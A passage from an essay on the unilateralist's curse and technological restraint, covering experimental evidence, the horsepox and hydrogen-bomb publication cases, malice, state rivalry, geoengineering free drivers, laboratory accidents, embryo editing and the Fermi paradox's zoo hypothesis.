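### Would rational actors need a remedy?

One objection is that the model's actors are foolish. They know that others are judging the same question but never consider what the others' inaction implies. Fully rational actors would correct for the curse without communicating.

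Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the 2016 paper, describe a simple case in which each actor sees either a green light, meaning the act is good, or a red one, meaning it is bad. Suppose each light is right 75 per cent of the time, good and bad acts are equally common, and the stakes are the same either way. One of three actors sees green. If the other two would act on a green light, this actor's choice matters only when both of them have seen red. With two reds and one green, the act has only a 25 per cent chance of being good, so the actor should hold back.

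But if everyone reasons this way and always holds back, their inaction no longer reveals what they saw. The actor's own green light is again the only evidence, and it favours going ahead. The stable solution is for everyone to act on a green light with some probability below one, about 0.43 for five actors.

If all five do so, a bad act goes ahead 43 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if each simply acted on its own judgement. The risk also stays close to 42 per cent however many actors there are, instead of climbing towards certainty, so larger numbers don't necessarily lead to disaster. But the five now miss 14 per cent of good acts. A majority vote would do better than even perfect reasoning by separate actors, going wrong only 10 per cent of the time in either direction.

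Few people seem to reason this way in any case. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces the results of a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers bid for something whose value only the seller knew. In one version, buyers who overlooked what the seller's acceptance revealed would bid too much, and the average bid was 3.78, when a rational buyer would have bid about 3. In a second version, the same oversight led to low bids, and the average was 0.74 instead of about 1. Where the oversight made no difference, the average was 2.03, almost exactly the rational amount. These buyers were bidding for their own profit, but avoiding the unilateralist's curse requires the same kind of reasoning that they failed to do.

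### How people decide when they can act alone

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. They gave hypothetical scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and had members of the public play games for money. In every case, the people who could impose an event on the group shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

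Participants acted too often because they often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible if things went badly, so they sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger. Fear of responsibility reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

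One of the games shows how these tendencies interact with group size. A prize is in box A or box B, with equal probability. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B, in which case everyone gets whatever is in B. Each player decides in advance how reliable a hint must be before they will insist on B, then receives a private hint along with its reliability, which ranges from 51 to 100 per cent.

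In *Unilateralist*, Baldava simulated this game using formulas fitted to the experiment's data. For a prize of one cent, the players' average threshold is about 76 per cent in a group of three and 77 per cent in a group of fifty, while the best threshold rises from about 75 to 97 per cent. The players are therefore about right in the small group and much too bold in the large one. If everyone used those average thresholds, a group of three that ought to open A would wrongly open B about 17 per cent of the time, and a group of fifty about 94 per cent of the time. With the best threshold, the group of fifty would make that mistake about 6 per cent of the time.

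When the prize is a dollar, the players' threshold is about four points higher, which makes them slightly too cautious in a group of three but barely helps in a group of fifty. Nothing in these results suggests that people raise their standards nearly enough as the number of capable actors grows. People deciding about a pandemic might be far more careful than people playing for a dollar, but the doctors and policymakers were still susceptible to the curse in their scenarios.

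### The horsepox experiment

In 2016, the virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta ordered fragments of DNA by post and assembled them into horsepox, a virus that scientists believed no longer existed in nature. Horsepox does not make people ill, but the same method could produce variola, the related virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it, and hardly anyone is immune today.

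*How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018) quotes the biotechnology researcher Gregory Lewis, who imagines 100 scientists each weighing up impartially whether to make horsepox. The virus remains unmade only if all 100 decide against it.

The unilateralist's curse applied again when the team sought to publish. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. Scientists had written to the publisher to object, but its internal committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. As Inglesby (2018) observes in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, a paper needs only one willing journal, so refusals by the others achieve little. He wants oversight to begin before an experiment receives funding. Evans sat on the World Health Organization's committee on smallpox research, but his team did not ask for its approval, and the committee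 learned of the work only after the virus existed.

Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, reply that the team had told the World Health Organization of its research interests, obtained every approval its institution required, and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. They wanted to test horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine. In their view, skilled scientists did not need their instructions and unskilled ones could not follow them. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, agree that the work would remain technically difficult after publication, which would rule out some attackers.

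Others dispute the benefits. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. Inglesby says the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a natural sample and would have shared it. Lentzos adds that the CDC would not allow the team to use the sample commercially, and Noyce and Evans acknowledge that synthesis gave them commercial freedom.

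Tonix, the company that paid for the work, hoped to sell the vaccine, and KPBS (2018) reported that one of its executives, Seth Lederman, had wanted horsepox for this purpose. The case therefore fits the model imperfectly, because the actors had something to gain besides the common good, and experts still disagree about whether the act was harmful. The decision structure does fit, because one team, one sponsor and one journal were enough to get the work done and published, and those who thought it unwise had no way to outvote them. Lentzos points out that even American policy would not have covered the experiment, because its reviews applied only to listed pathogens and government-funded research.

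### The hydrogen bomb article

In the late 1970s, as far as outsiders knew, only four governments understood how a hydrogen bomb worked, and none had revealed it. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* believed this secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. The journalist Howard Morland pieced together the mechanism, and the magazine prepared to print it. Bostrom and colleagues report that the staff had considered the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb and thought the benefits outweighed it.

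The government went to court, and on 9 March 1979 the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* temporarily forbade the magazine, its employees and its agents to publish the restricted material (Warren, 1979). A preliminary injunction followed. The Progressive argued that the article would not cause the immediate, direct and irreparable harm that could justify censorship.

The order bound one publisher, but others could obtain the same information. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Parker, 2009) recounts that physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers then printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, later described the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter and several more threatened to. The government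 gave up, and Morland's article appeared in November.

Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether the magazine was wrong. The case is better evidence about enforcement, because stopping the most visible capable actor did not help and the attempt attracted other capable actors.

### Shared errors

Critics can fairly object that the model exaggerates the risk by treating each actor's error as independent. The newspapers in the *Progressive* affair each knew about the lawsuit and what the others had printed, and scientists read the same journals and learn from the same teachers.

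If all five actors always made exactly the same error, they would in effect be one actor, and the chance of going ahead with an act worth −1 would fall from 57.8 to 15.9 per cent. If half of the variance in each actor's error comes from a common source, such as a flawed study they have all read, the chance is about 41 per cent, so the curse is weaker but still substantial.

The same correlation weakens the remedies. When five actors with independent errors average their estimates, they go ahead with the harmful act 1.3 per cent of the time. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, they do so nearly 10 per cent of the time, because averaging cannot remove an error that everybody makes. A group that wants the benefit of joint decisions therefore needs members who think independently. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", allows for such independence.

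### Lone dissenters

The most uncomfortable objection is that this principle would have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought it wrong to leak them, so he would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them. The 2013 version adds that, on this principle, Galileo should perhaps have heeded the Church, and calls the implication embarrassing. It also raises the worry that conformity helps powerful groups coordinate, which is bad for society when the group is, for example, the bosses of a criminal cartel.

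Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone actors who were right and forget those who were wrong. They add that the imagined vote on Ellsberg's leak could include the American public, who might have approved it. The curse may also have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. If that deference has weakened, as it plausibly has in science, where originality is rewarded, the curse now has less to offset. Otherwise, removing the curse alone could make matters worse.

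The reply about the electorate is convenient, because almost any dissenter can imagine a public that would approve. It also doesn't work when the public would have to learn the secret to judge the act. The argument about deference is better, but nobody has measured how strong the opposing bias is in any particular field.

A more useful distinction is whether others can undo a mistake. If Galileo had been wrong about the Sun, other astronomers could easily have corrected him. A general rule against acting alone would have suppressed many attempts like his while making people only slightly safer. In 1859, by contrast, the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, where almost none lived in the wild. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

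## Malice, profit, accident and changes of mind

Thomas Austin and his neighbours could have disagreed about rabbits in good faith. Restraint also breaks down for reasons other than honest disagreement. Some people want the harm, some profit from the act that causes it, careful people have accidents, and a group that agrees to hold back today may have different members and opinions in ten years. A remedy for one of these failures often does nothing about another.

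### Malice

Some people who might use a weapon of mass destruction fall outside the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilization whatever the consequences for themselves. Bostrom's list of motives includes ideological hatred, delusion and extortion, and deterrence can work on some of these people. An extortionist usually wants to live to spend the money, so the threat of prison may deter him. But the police have nothing to threaten someone with if he expects to die in the attack. Bostrom argues that for a destructive enough technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator.

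He judges it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, but he offers no count. The record of attempted mass killing is hard to compare with this figure because it shows only what people managed to try, not what they would have done with better weapons.

The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy cult whose leader preached a coming apocalypse and whose thousands of members included trained scientists. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they had grown a strain used in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have caught the disease. Their attempts to make botulinum toxin also failed. In March 1995 they released sarin on the Tokyo subway by puncturing plastic bags with umbrellas. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, though purer sarin and a better way of spreading it would have killed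 many more. The cult had motive and money, but it kept the work within a small, trusted circle that lacked much of the necessary skill.

So Aum's failure is evidence of how difficult such attacks are, but only weak evidence of how many people share its aims. Righetti's estimates allow a rough check of Bostrom's guess. If all eight billion people had the means, even the low rate of attempts that Righetti assumes for people outside biology would produce up to 240 virus attacks a year. Most of those attackers would presumably want to kill particular enemies rather than end civilization, so the figure does not confirm Bostrom's guess, but it makes the guess seem less extreme.

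If malice is the problem, attempts should be rare and mostly incompetent while the technique is hard, and should multiply once it becomes easy. The useful remedies keep the capability away from malicious people or stop them in time. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, the United States tightened its vetting of staff who handle dangerous pathogens. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, who already had the skill and access that Aum lacked. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in such vetting. An attacker can look for a country with laxer rules, and the rules mostly guard samples of microbes, although information and equipment increasingly matter more. If the ingredients are available everywhere, the only remaining remedy is preventive policing.

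In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom pays little attention to what the residual is like. Its membership changes, much as the richest 1 per cent are different people from year to year, so it is more useful to ask what turns somebody into a member. Ćirković's answer is totalitarianism, which radicalizes both its believers and its victims. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

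If this is right, heavy surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to catch. Ćirković would rather invest in deradicalization, which could gain some time even without reducing the residual to zero. But a novel is weak evidence, and Aum recruited in a democracy, even if the cult itself was run in a totalitarian way. The objection does show that the size of the residual depends partly on policy, but even a smaller residual can be fatal where one attacker is enough.

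### Rivalry between states

Ordinary motives can be just as dangerous as apocalyptic ones. In what Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. His example is a nuclear first strike that is safe for whoever launches it.

By the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers had missiles, notably on submarines, that would probably survive a surprise attack, so neither could expect to strike first without suffering terrible retaliation. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, one warhead can destroy others over a wide area, and nobody can detect a launch in time to respond. In that world, the side that strikes first destroys the other and survives more or less intact.

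Fear of being struck first undermines restraint. Suppose a state would lose a tenth of everything it values by striking first, and all of it if its rival struck first. Waiting is then the worse choice if the state thinks its rival is more than 10 per cent likely to attack. The rival can make the same calculation, and knows that its own nervousness gives the first state a reason to attack. If each side's weapons would survive a first strike, the attacker would also lose nearly everything in the retaliation, and the threshold would rise from 10 per cent to almost 100.

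Rivalry can also push a state into a gamble that nobody wants. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed it would not. Bostrom asks what the Manhattan Project's leaders would have done if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and ten more years of study were needed to settle the matter. They would have wanted everybody to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

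A strong incentive can tempt a normal government to launch a first strike, so the number of capable actors matters much less here than it does with malice. Even a handful of nuclear powers can be dangerous, though they would be little worry if only one government in a million would ever strike first. Because the danger depends on incentives, failures should cluster in crises. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, but scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was very low throughout the Cold War.

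Police surveillance is useless against this danger, because the state that controls the police is the one tempted to act. Weapons that can survive an attack help, and so do better relations between states. Bostrom notes that the ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do. Making a few governments friendlier is hard, but easier than changing the minds of almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual. He thinks a reliable solution needs global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement when their security is at stake.

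### Small private gains

A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom's extreme version of global warming is the main example. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of income would tempt half of humanity, and cites as evidence how little most people give to global charities. He concedes that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good, which would make the true figure higher.

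Moral improvement would help only a little. Suppose people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a gain of 2 per cent of income to tempt half of them instead of 1 per cent. This would prevent disaster only if the actual gain were between 1 and 2 per cent. If the gain could be anything from 0.1 to 100 per cent of income, with each factor of ten equally likely, the chance of its falling in that range is only about one in ten.

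Violations for profit should be common, open and sensitive to price. This makes them easier to deter than malicious ones, since people who act for money respond to taxes and fines. But a tax works only if enough states adopt it, and each state gains if its own industry escapes it.

### The free driver

A free rider enjoys a public good without paying for it. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) describes the opposite problem. Countries do too little to cut emissions because it is expensive, but one country might cool the planet too much by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, because this is so cheap. Weitzman cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year, which a medium-sized economy could afford.

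In the model, each country *i* has a preferred amount of cooling, *x*ᵢ, and everybody has to live with the same actual amount, *y*. Any country can add to *y* at no cost, and nobody can take away what another has added. A country that wants more will keep spraying until it is satisfied, so

*y* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

The country that wants the highest level, the free driver, sets it for all. Unlike the actors in the unilateralist's curse, who share a goal but misjudge how to reach it, these countries want different things, so sharing evidence or averaging estimates would not resolve their disagreement.

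Weitzman assumes that too much cooling is worse than too little, and suggests treating it as three times as bad. If five countries with equal populations want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling, each loses three points for every unit above its preferred level and one point for every unit below it.

| Rule | Resulting level | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may spray | 0 | 16 |
| An increase needs three-quarters of the votes | 1 | 15 |
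| An increase needs a simple majority | 2 | 18 |
| Anyone may spray | 10 | 102 |

The three-quarters rule does best, and Weitzman proves that it always will if too much cooling is three times as bad as too little for every country. A ban does almost as well in this example because most countries want little cooling. If four of the five wanted 10 units, the ban would do at least 40 points of harm and the free driver would do little.

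Weitzman proposes a world assembly with votes in proportion to population, in which three-quarters would have to approve any increase and one-quarter could force a reduction. Nobody has to pay for compliance, which avoids the dispute over payment that has held up climate agreements. But he calls the scheme naive because binding international votes have very few precedents. His model also leaves out threats and side payments between states, either of which might restrain a free driver.

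No such driver has appeared. According to Legal Planet's *The politics of geoengineering are getting stranger* (2025), nobody is doing solar geoengineering, and probably only two to a dozen major players could do it after a decade or so of development. GAO, the US government's audit office, also considers the technology for large-scale use immature.

Private firms have nonetheless begun. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes how the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. When Mexico said it would ban the practice, the company moved to Nevada and California. The US environmental regulator demanded information, and the company disclosed that it had released about a tenth of a ton (EPA, 2025). That is far too little to affect the climate. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991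 released millions of tons and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. The company was still launching balloons in February 2026, though *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) estimates that it has only enough cash for 13 months.

Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, is a more serious venture. It has raised $75 million, according to SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026), or 28 per cent of the $267 million that the whole field had received by the end of 2025. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that outdoor experiments might begin in April. Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology, dates outdoor tests of the equipment to 2024 in *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, but Poulin found it unclear whether any outdoor tests had taken place.

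Britain has spent or committed the most of any government, about $64 million, and plans a few small outdoor experiments. Australia pays for trials that spray salt water over the Great Barrier Reef to brighten the clouds. China has reported only $1.8 million, but SRM360 warns that information about it is scarce.

Make Sunsets left Mexico under threat of a ban and carried on elsewhere. A local ban can therefore move a profit-seeking firm without stopping it, whereas a member of the apocalyptic residual would not have obeyed at all. Researchers at the University of Houston (2026) counted 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both in 38 American states since 2023, and outright bans in Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana. IO+ describes a de facto moratorium under the UN biodiversity convention that does not explicitly forbid small-scale commercial research. Lazard (2026),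 in *Planetary Power*, records two resolutions proposed at the UN Environment Assembly, neither of which passed.

### Accident

In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. The world's last natural case had occurred in Somalia ten months earlier. Parker worked one floor above a laboratory where the virologist Henry Bedson studied the virus. Bedson had no wish to release it, and his research supported the campaign to eradicate it. Parker died in September, and her mother caught a mild case and recovered. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had travelled up a service duct. Others dispute the route, but the laboratory had been handling the strain that infected her.

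Quarantine and vaccination stopped the outbreak there. SARS also infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing within a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic. The Beijing outbreak spread to nine people and killed one.

An actor can therefore sincerely intend to refrain and still cause the harm. Everyone who holds the virus adds to the risk, however good their motives. Better containment and fewer holders reduce that risk, but vetting motives does not. If 75 laboratories each had a one-in-500 chance of a release in a given year, the chance of at least one release would be 14 per cent. With two laboratories it would be 0.4 per cent. Governments reduced the number of holders after smallpox was eradicated, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, now officially keep the virus. A rule meant to prevent accidents has to forbid possession or risky work,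 because a rule against release forbids only what nobody meant to do. People who run AI systems that act without instruction may face a similar problem.

Some accidents happen because nobody knows the act is dangerous. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. They had assumed one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

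Bostrom calls a technology Type-0 if it has a hidden flaw of this kind that is large enough to devastate civilization. Even perfectly coordinated actors would go ahead with it, because they would all be unaware of the flaw and believe the benefits outweighed the risks. More careful study by whoever goes first might reveal the flaw, but only if less careful people do not then rush in.

### Changes of mind

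Restraint has to last as long as the danger does. Suppose 1,000 people have a dangerous skill, and each year 50 of them retire and 50 newcomers take their place. Over twenty years, 2,000 people will have to refrain, and half of them will have arrived after the original group agreed to do so.

Human embryo editing shows how such an agreement can fail. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies was less restrictive, saying that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several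 American scientists had heard about his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none warned the public.

Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. These responses may deter imitators, but they came after the births, and a third edited child was born in 2019.

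The experiment also failed to produce a lasting agreement. Eighteen scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium in 2019, and in May 2025 three leading organizations in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year one. That year, investors backed new American companies that intend to work on editing embryos. One of them, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding and says it will first study whether the technique can be made safe. More than 70 countries prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos, but the United States relies on a budget clause that stops the regulator from considering applications, and Congress has to renew it every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later.

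Opinion about geoengineering has shifted without any scandal. The subject was long taboo among climate scientists, and only a few years ago hundreds of researchers signed a call to end public funding for it. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik on deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The organizer attributed the change to the failure to control warming. The people who broke the taboo may be right, but anyone relying on the taboo for safety would have lost that protection either way.

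A permanent law with an institution to enforce it survives changes of personnel better than a professional understanding does. But the law can still be repealed, so a restriction has to keep its political support for as long as the capability exists.

### Why restraint often lasts

The worst has happened surprisingly rarely, given so many ways to fail. Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and from experienced colleagues and cannot fully write down. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish its nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of how it made the material before, and most of the experts had left, so relearning the process took years. If a nuclear power can have this much trouble repeating its own work, a small group with a published recipe is likely to have more. The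 need for tacit knowledge can keep the number of capable actors far below the number who have read the instructions. Righetti's scenario in which AI systems coach amateurs through laboratory work is worrying because coaching could supply some of that knowledge.

Cost excludes others. Geoengineering at eight billion dollars a year is cheap for a large state but unaffordable for nearly everyone else, so at most a dozen actors could do it. This protection is usually temporary, because costs tend to fall as a technology matures.

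Norms can hold back people who have the skill and the money. In 2024, Harvard researchers abandoned a planned stratospheric experiment after opposition from Indigenous and environmental groups, and the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a cloud-brightening test. No law had forbidden either experiment. But norms work best on people who care about their reputation and act in public. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that similar efforts are advancing in less visible settings.

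Most actors with a dangerous capability also have no reason to use it. A biologist gains nothing from an epidemic, and a government that can expect retaliation gains nothing from a nuclear war. This is why nine nuclear states have not used the bomb in war since 1945, and why that record would be much less reassuring if a first strike were safe or millions of people had the bomb.

Restraint may succeed more often than the historical record suggests. Bostrom notes that scientists' attempts to censor themselves look half-hearted and ineffectual, but that the public would probably never hear of an attempt that had worked completely.

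## Shared choice or enforced rule: a test from the search for extraterrestrial life

Astronomers have long argued about a case in which every capable actor may have refrained. In 1950 Enrico Fermi, who had gone along with Szilard's pact eleven years earlier, asked his colleagues over lunch, "Where is everybody?" He meant visitors from other stars. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) gives the median age of Earth-like planets in the Galaxy as 6.4 billion years, nearly two billion more than the Earth's. Settling the whole Galaxy would take between one million and 100 million years. If other civilizations exist, some should have arrived long ago, and their absence is the Fermi paradox.

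### Why "they all chose not to come" is a weak answer

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, calculated that explorers would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years if they travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and their colonies sent out expeditions of their own. Pauses between voyages might double that time. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old, so Hart thought it very unlikely that other civilizations existed but had not had time to reach Earth.

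Many people suggested that extraterrestrials had not come to Earth because they chose to stay at home, perhaps preferring spiritual contemplation. Hart replied that this might explain why the inhabitants of a planet near Vega did not come in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later, or in any later generation, might have felt differently. Even if they never changed their minds, that would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. The explanation works only if every civilization stays at home at all times, so a motive that keeps 90 per cent of them there is not enough.

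If 100 civilizations act independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of never setting out, the chance that all of them stay at home is about 1 in 38,000. For an even chance that none of the 10,000 civilizations Hart mentions ever set out, each would need a 99.993 per cent chance of staying at home for its entire history.

A civilization also contains many groups. Shkurko (2024), in *The social science perspective on the Fermi paradox*, argues that when one member can do something alone, the variety of motives practically guarantees that somebody will. An act that needs millions of people may never happen because they fail to coordinate, but wealth and better technology let smaller groups carry out such projects. Math Scholar's *Where are the extraterrestrials?* (2025) adds that contacting the Earth would take very few resources for a very advanced civilization, or even for one individual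 in it, and that nobody can call back a signal once it is sent. Contact therefore has the same structure as a harm that a single use can cause, whether or not contact is harmful, because one message is enough to end the silence.

Brin (1983), in *The 'Great Silence'*, turned the objection into the general principle that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. Ćirković explains this principle as a preference for explanations with few independent causes. A nuclear war in one civilization explains nothing about the others, so if they all destroyed themselves, the same disaster had to happen separately on every planet. Ćirković calls an explanation that needs so many separate causes "soft".

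One possibility Brin considered avoids the problem. Suppose one civilization in 10,000 hates all others and releases self-replicating machines that destroy newcomers soon after they discover radio. The Galaxy would then be silent without any agreement among the other civilizations.

### The zoo hypothesis

The astronomer John Ball suggested in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that other civilizations have set our region aside as a wilderness area or zoo. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1985), he argued that silence could suit both sides, because humans would have almost nothing left to discover if these civilizations handed over everything they knew. Ball thought a mixture more likely than a single policy shared by all, with some civilizations perhaps watching us and others too primitive to know we exist.

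Later writers have usually treated the zoo as an agreement, because one dissenter could end it. The astronomer Frank Drake saw nothing in human history to support a shared ethic of leaving other civilizations alone. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) quotes the scientists Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, who point out that civilizations with separate origins would all have to adopt the same rules and perhaps keep them for billions of years. A local agreement would not be enough, because the Earth's neighbours change as stars move relative to one another in their orbits around the Galaxy.

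Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) nevertheless keep the zoo hypothesis in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?* They find every other explanation worse, except the possibility that such civilizations are extremely rare or absent.

### One early civilization sets the rule

If one civilization imposed the rule, the others would not each have to choose it. In a passage that Science Frontiers reprinted, Brin imagined a gentle version in which an old and noble species teaches later ones to respect the hidden potential of life. In Thomas Hair's 2011 simulations, the first civilization could have the Galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years. That might be long enough for it to shape the next civilization, which would shape the one after that.

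The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan objected that influence cannot travel faster than light. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, placed between 100 and 10,000 civilizations at random in a ring around the centre of the Galaxy, roughly 23,000 to 29,000 light years out. Their arrival times followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of between 650 million and 1.5 billion years. For each civilization and the next one to arise, Forgan calculated

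*H* = *c*²*t*² − *d*²

where *t* is the time between their arrivals, *d* is the distance between them and *c* is the speed of light. If *H* is positive, a signal from the earlier civilization can reach the later one before it builds its first radio telescope. If *H* is negative, the later civilization develops its own customs first, and what Forgan calls the chain of culture breaks.

Forgan also used a more realistic simulation that accounted for how stars formed across the Galaxy. When complex life was rare, the chain broke at least once in each of 30 runs, and it broke more often in a more crowded galaxy. Forgan expected several regional cultures to form instead of one, unless an early civilization lasted long enough to repair every break.

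The 2011 paper probably exaggerates the problem. It converts one value of *H* into about 50 million years of advance signalling, but at the true speed of light that value corresponds to only about 146,000 years. Light crosses the ring in less than 60,000 years, so a million-year gap between arrivals leaves ample time for a signal. If arrival times have a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years, a rough calculation gives about 600 broken links among 10,000 civilizations, but only a 6 per cent chance of any break among 100. Distance therefore breaks the chain in a crowded galaxy, but in a sparse one the greater difficulty is that a civilization may die out before the next one appears.

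### Club or cliques

In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) added civilizations' lifetimes to the model. The first civilization to arise leads a group, and every later one joins if the leader's signals reach it early enough for the two to communicate before either dies out. The earliest civilization left over leads a second group, and so on until every civilization belongs to a group. If there is only one group, it is a Galactic Club, which could agree on one rule, but if there are several, they are cliques, each likely to have its own norms.

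Forgan varied the number of civilizations, the spread of their arrival times, and the average and spread of their lifetimes, and ran each combination 30 times. When civilizations lasted 100,000 years on average and their arrivals had a standard deviation of 100 million years, each civilization formed its own group until there were more than 300. When the standard deviation was one million years and there were over 1,000 civilizations, the number of groups fell to about three.

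Reducing the number of groups to one required longer lifetimes. The paper gives an average of about 250,000 years in its results, more than a million in its conclusions and several million in its abstract, so only the direction of the effect is reliable. Civilizations have to last very long and arise close together in time, whereas Hair's argument called for a long gap after the first.

The two requirements arise because the gap between the civilizations can be too short or too long. Suppose the first civilization lasts 100,000 years and the second arises 60,000 light years away. If the second appears less than 60,000 years after the first, the rule will not have reached it yet. If it appears more than 100,000 years after, the first will no longer exist. Hair's head start of 300 million years therefore helps only if the first civilization survives that long.

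Forgan thought it unlikely that so many civilizations would arise so close together. He also found that one ancient, long-lived civilization could not unite the Galaxy when the others were short-lived, which he attributed to the distances involved. But a civilization that arose 100,000 years before all the others and outlived them could reach each of them with its signals in time. The repair is therefore logically possible, but it assumes an exceptional civilization.

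The model covers only how groups begin. Cliques might later meet and negotiate a common rule, or one might conquer the others. Forgan thinks that if a galaxy-wide rule exists, somebody has most likely imposed it by political or military means, perhaps against the wishes of the Galaxy's other inhabitants.

### What an enforcer needs

An enforced rule removes the need for a shared choice only if the enforcer arrives early, reaches everyone and lasts. An enforcer that arrives late meets civilizations that already have their own customs and the means to defend them, and one of them may already have sent a message.

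An enforcer that controls only some civilizations still depends on the others choosing to hold back. If it controlled 9,900 of Hart's 10,000 civilizations, and each of the other 100 had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all 100 would do so is only about 1 in 38,000. The enforcer must also be able to compel obedience as well as communicate. Forgan's simulations count a civilization as connected if a signal arrives in time, but they include nothing that would make it obey. An enforcer 30,000 light years from a violator would learn of the violation 30,000 years late, perhaps after the forbidden message had reached the Earth. To prevent violations, it would need to station forces near every possible violator beforehand, which would require preventive policing on an enormous scale.

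Force can also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) relays the objection that an enforcer has to tell others about a forbidden region. Shooting at their starships is a poor way to tell them, and a civilization that controls many star systems may shoot back.

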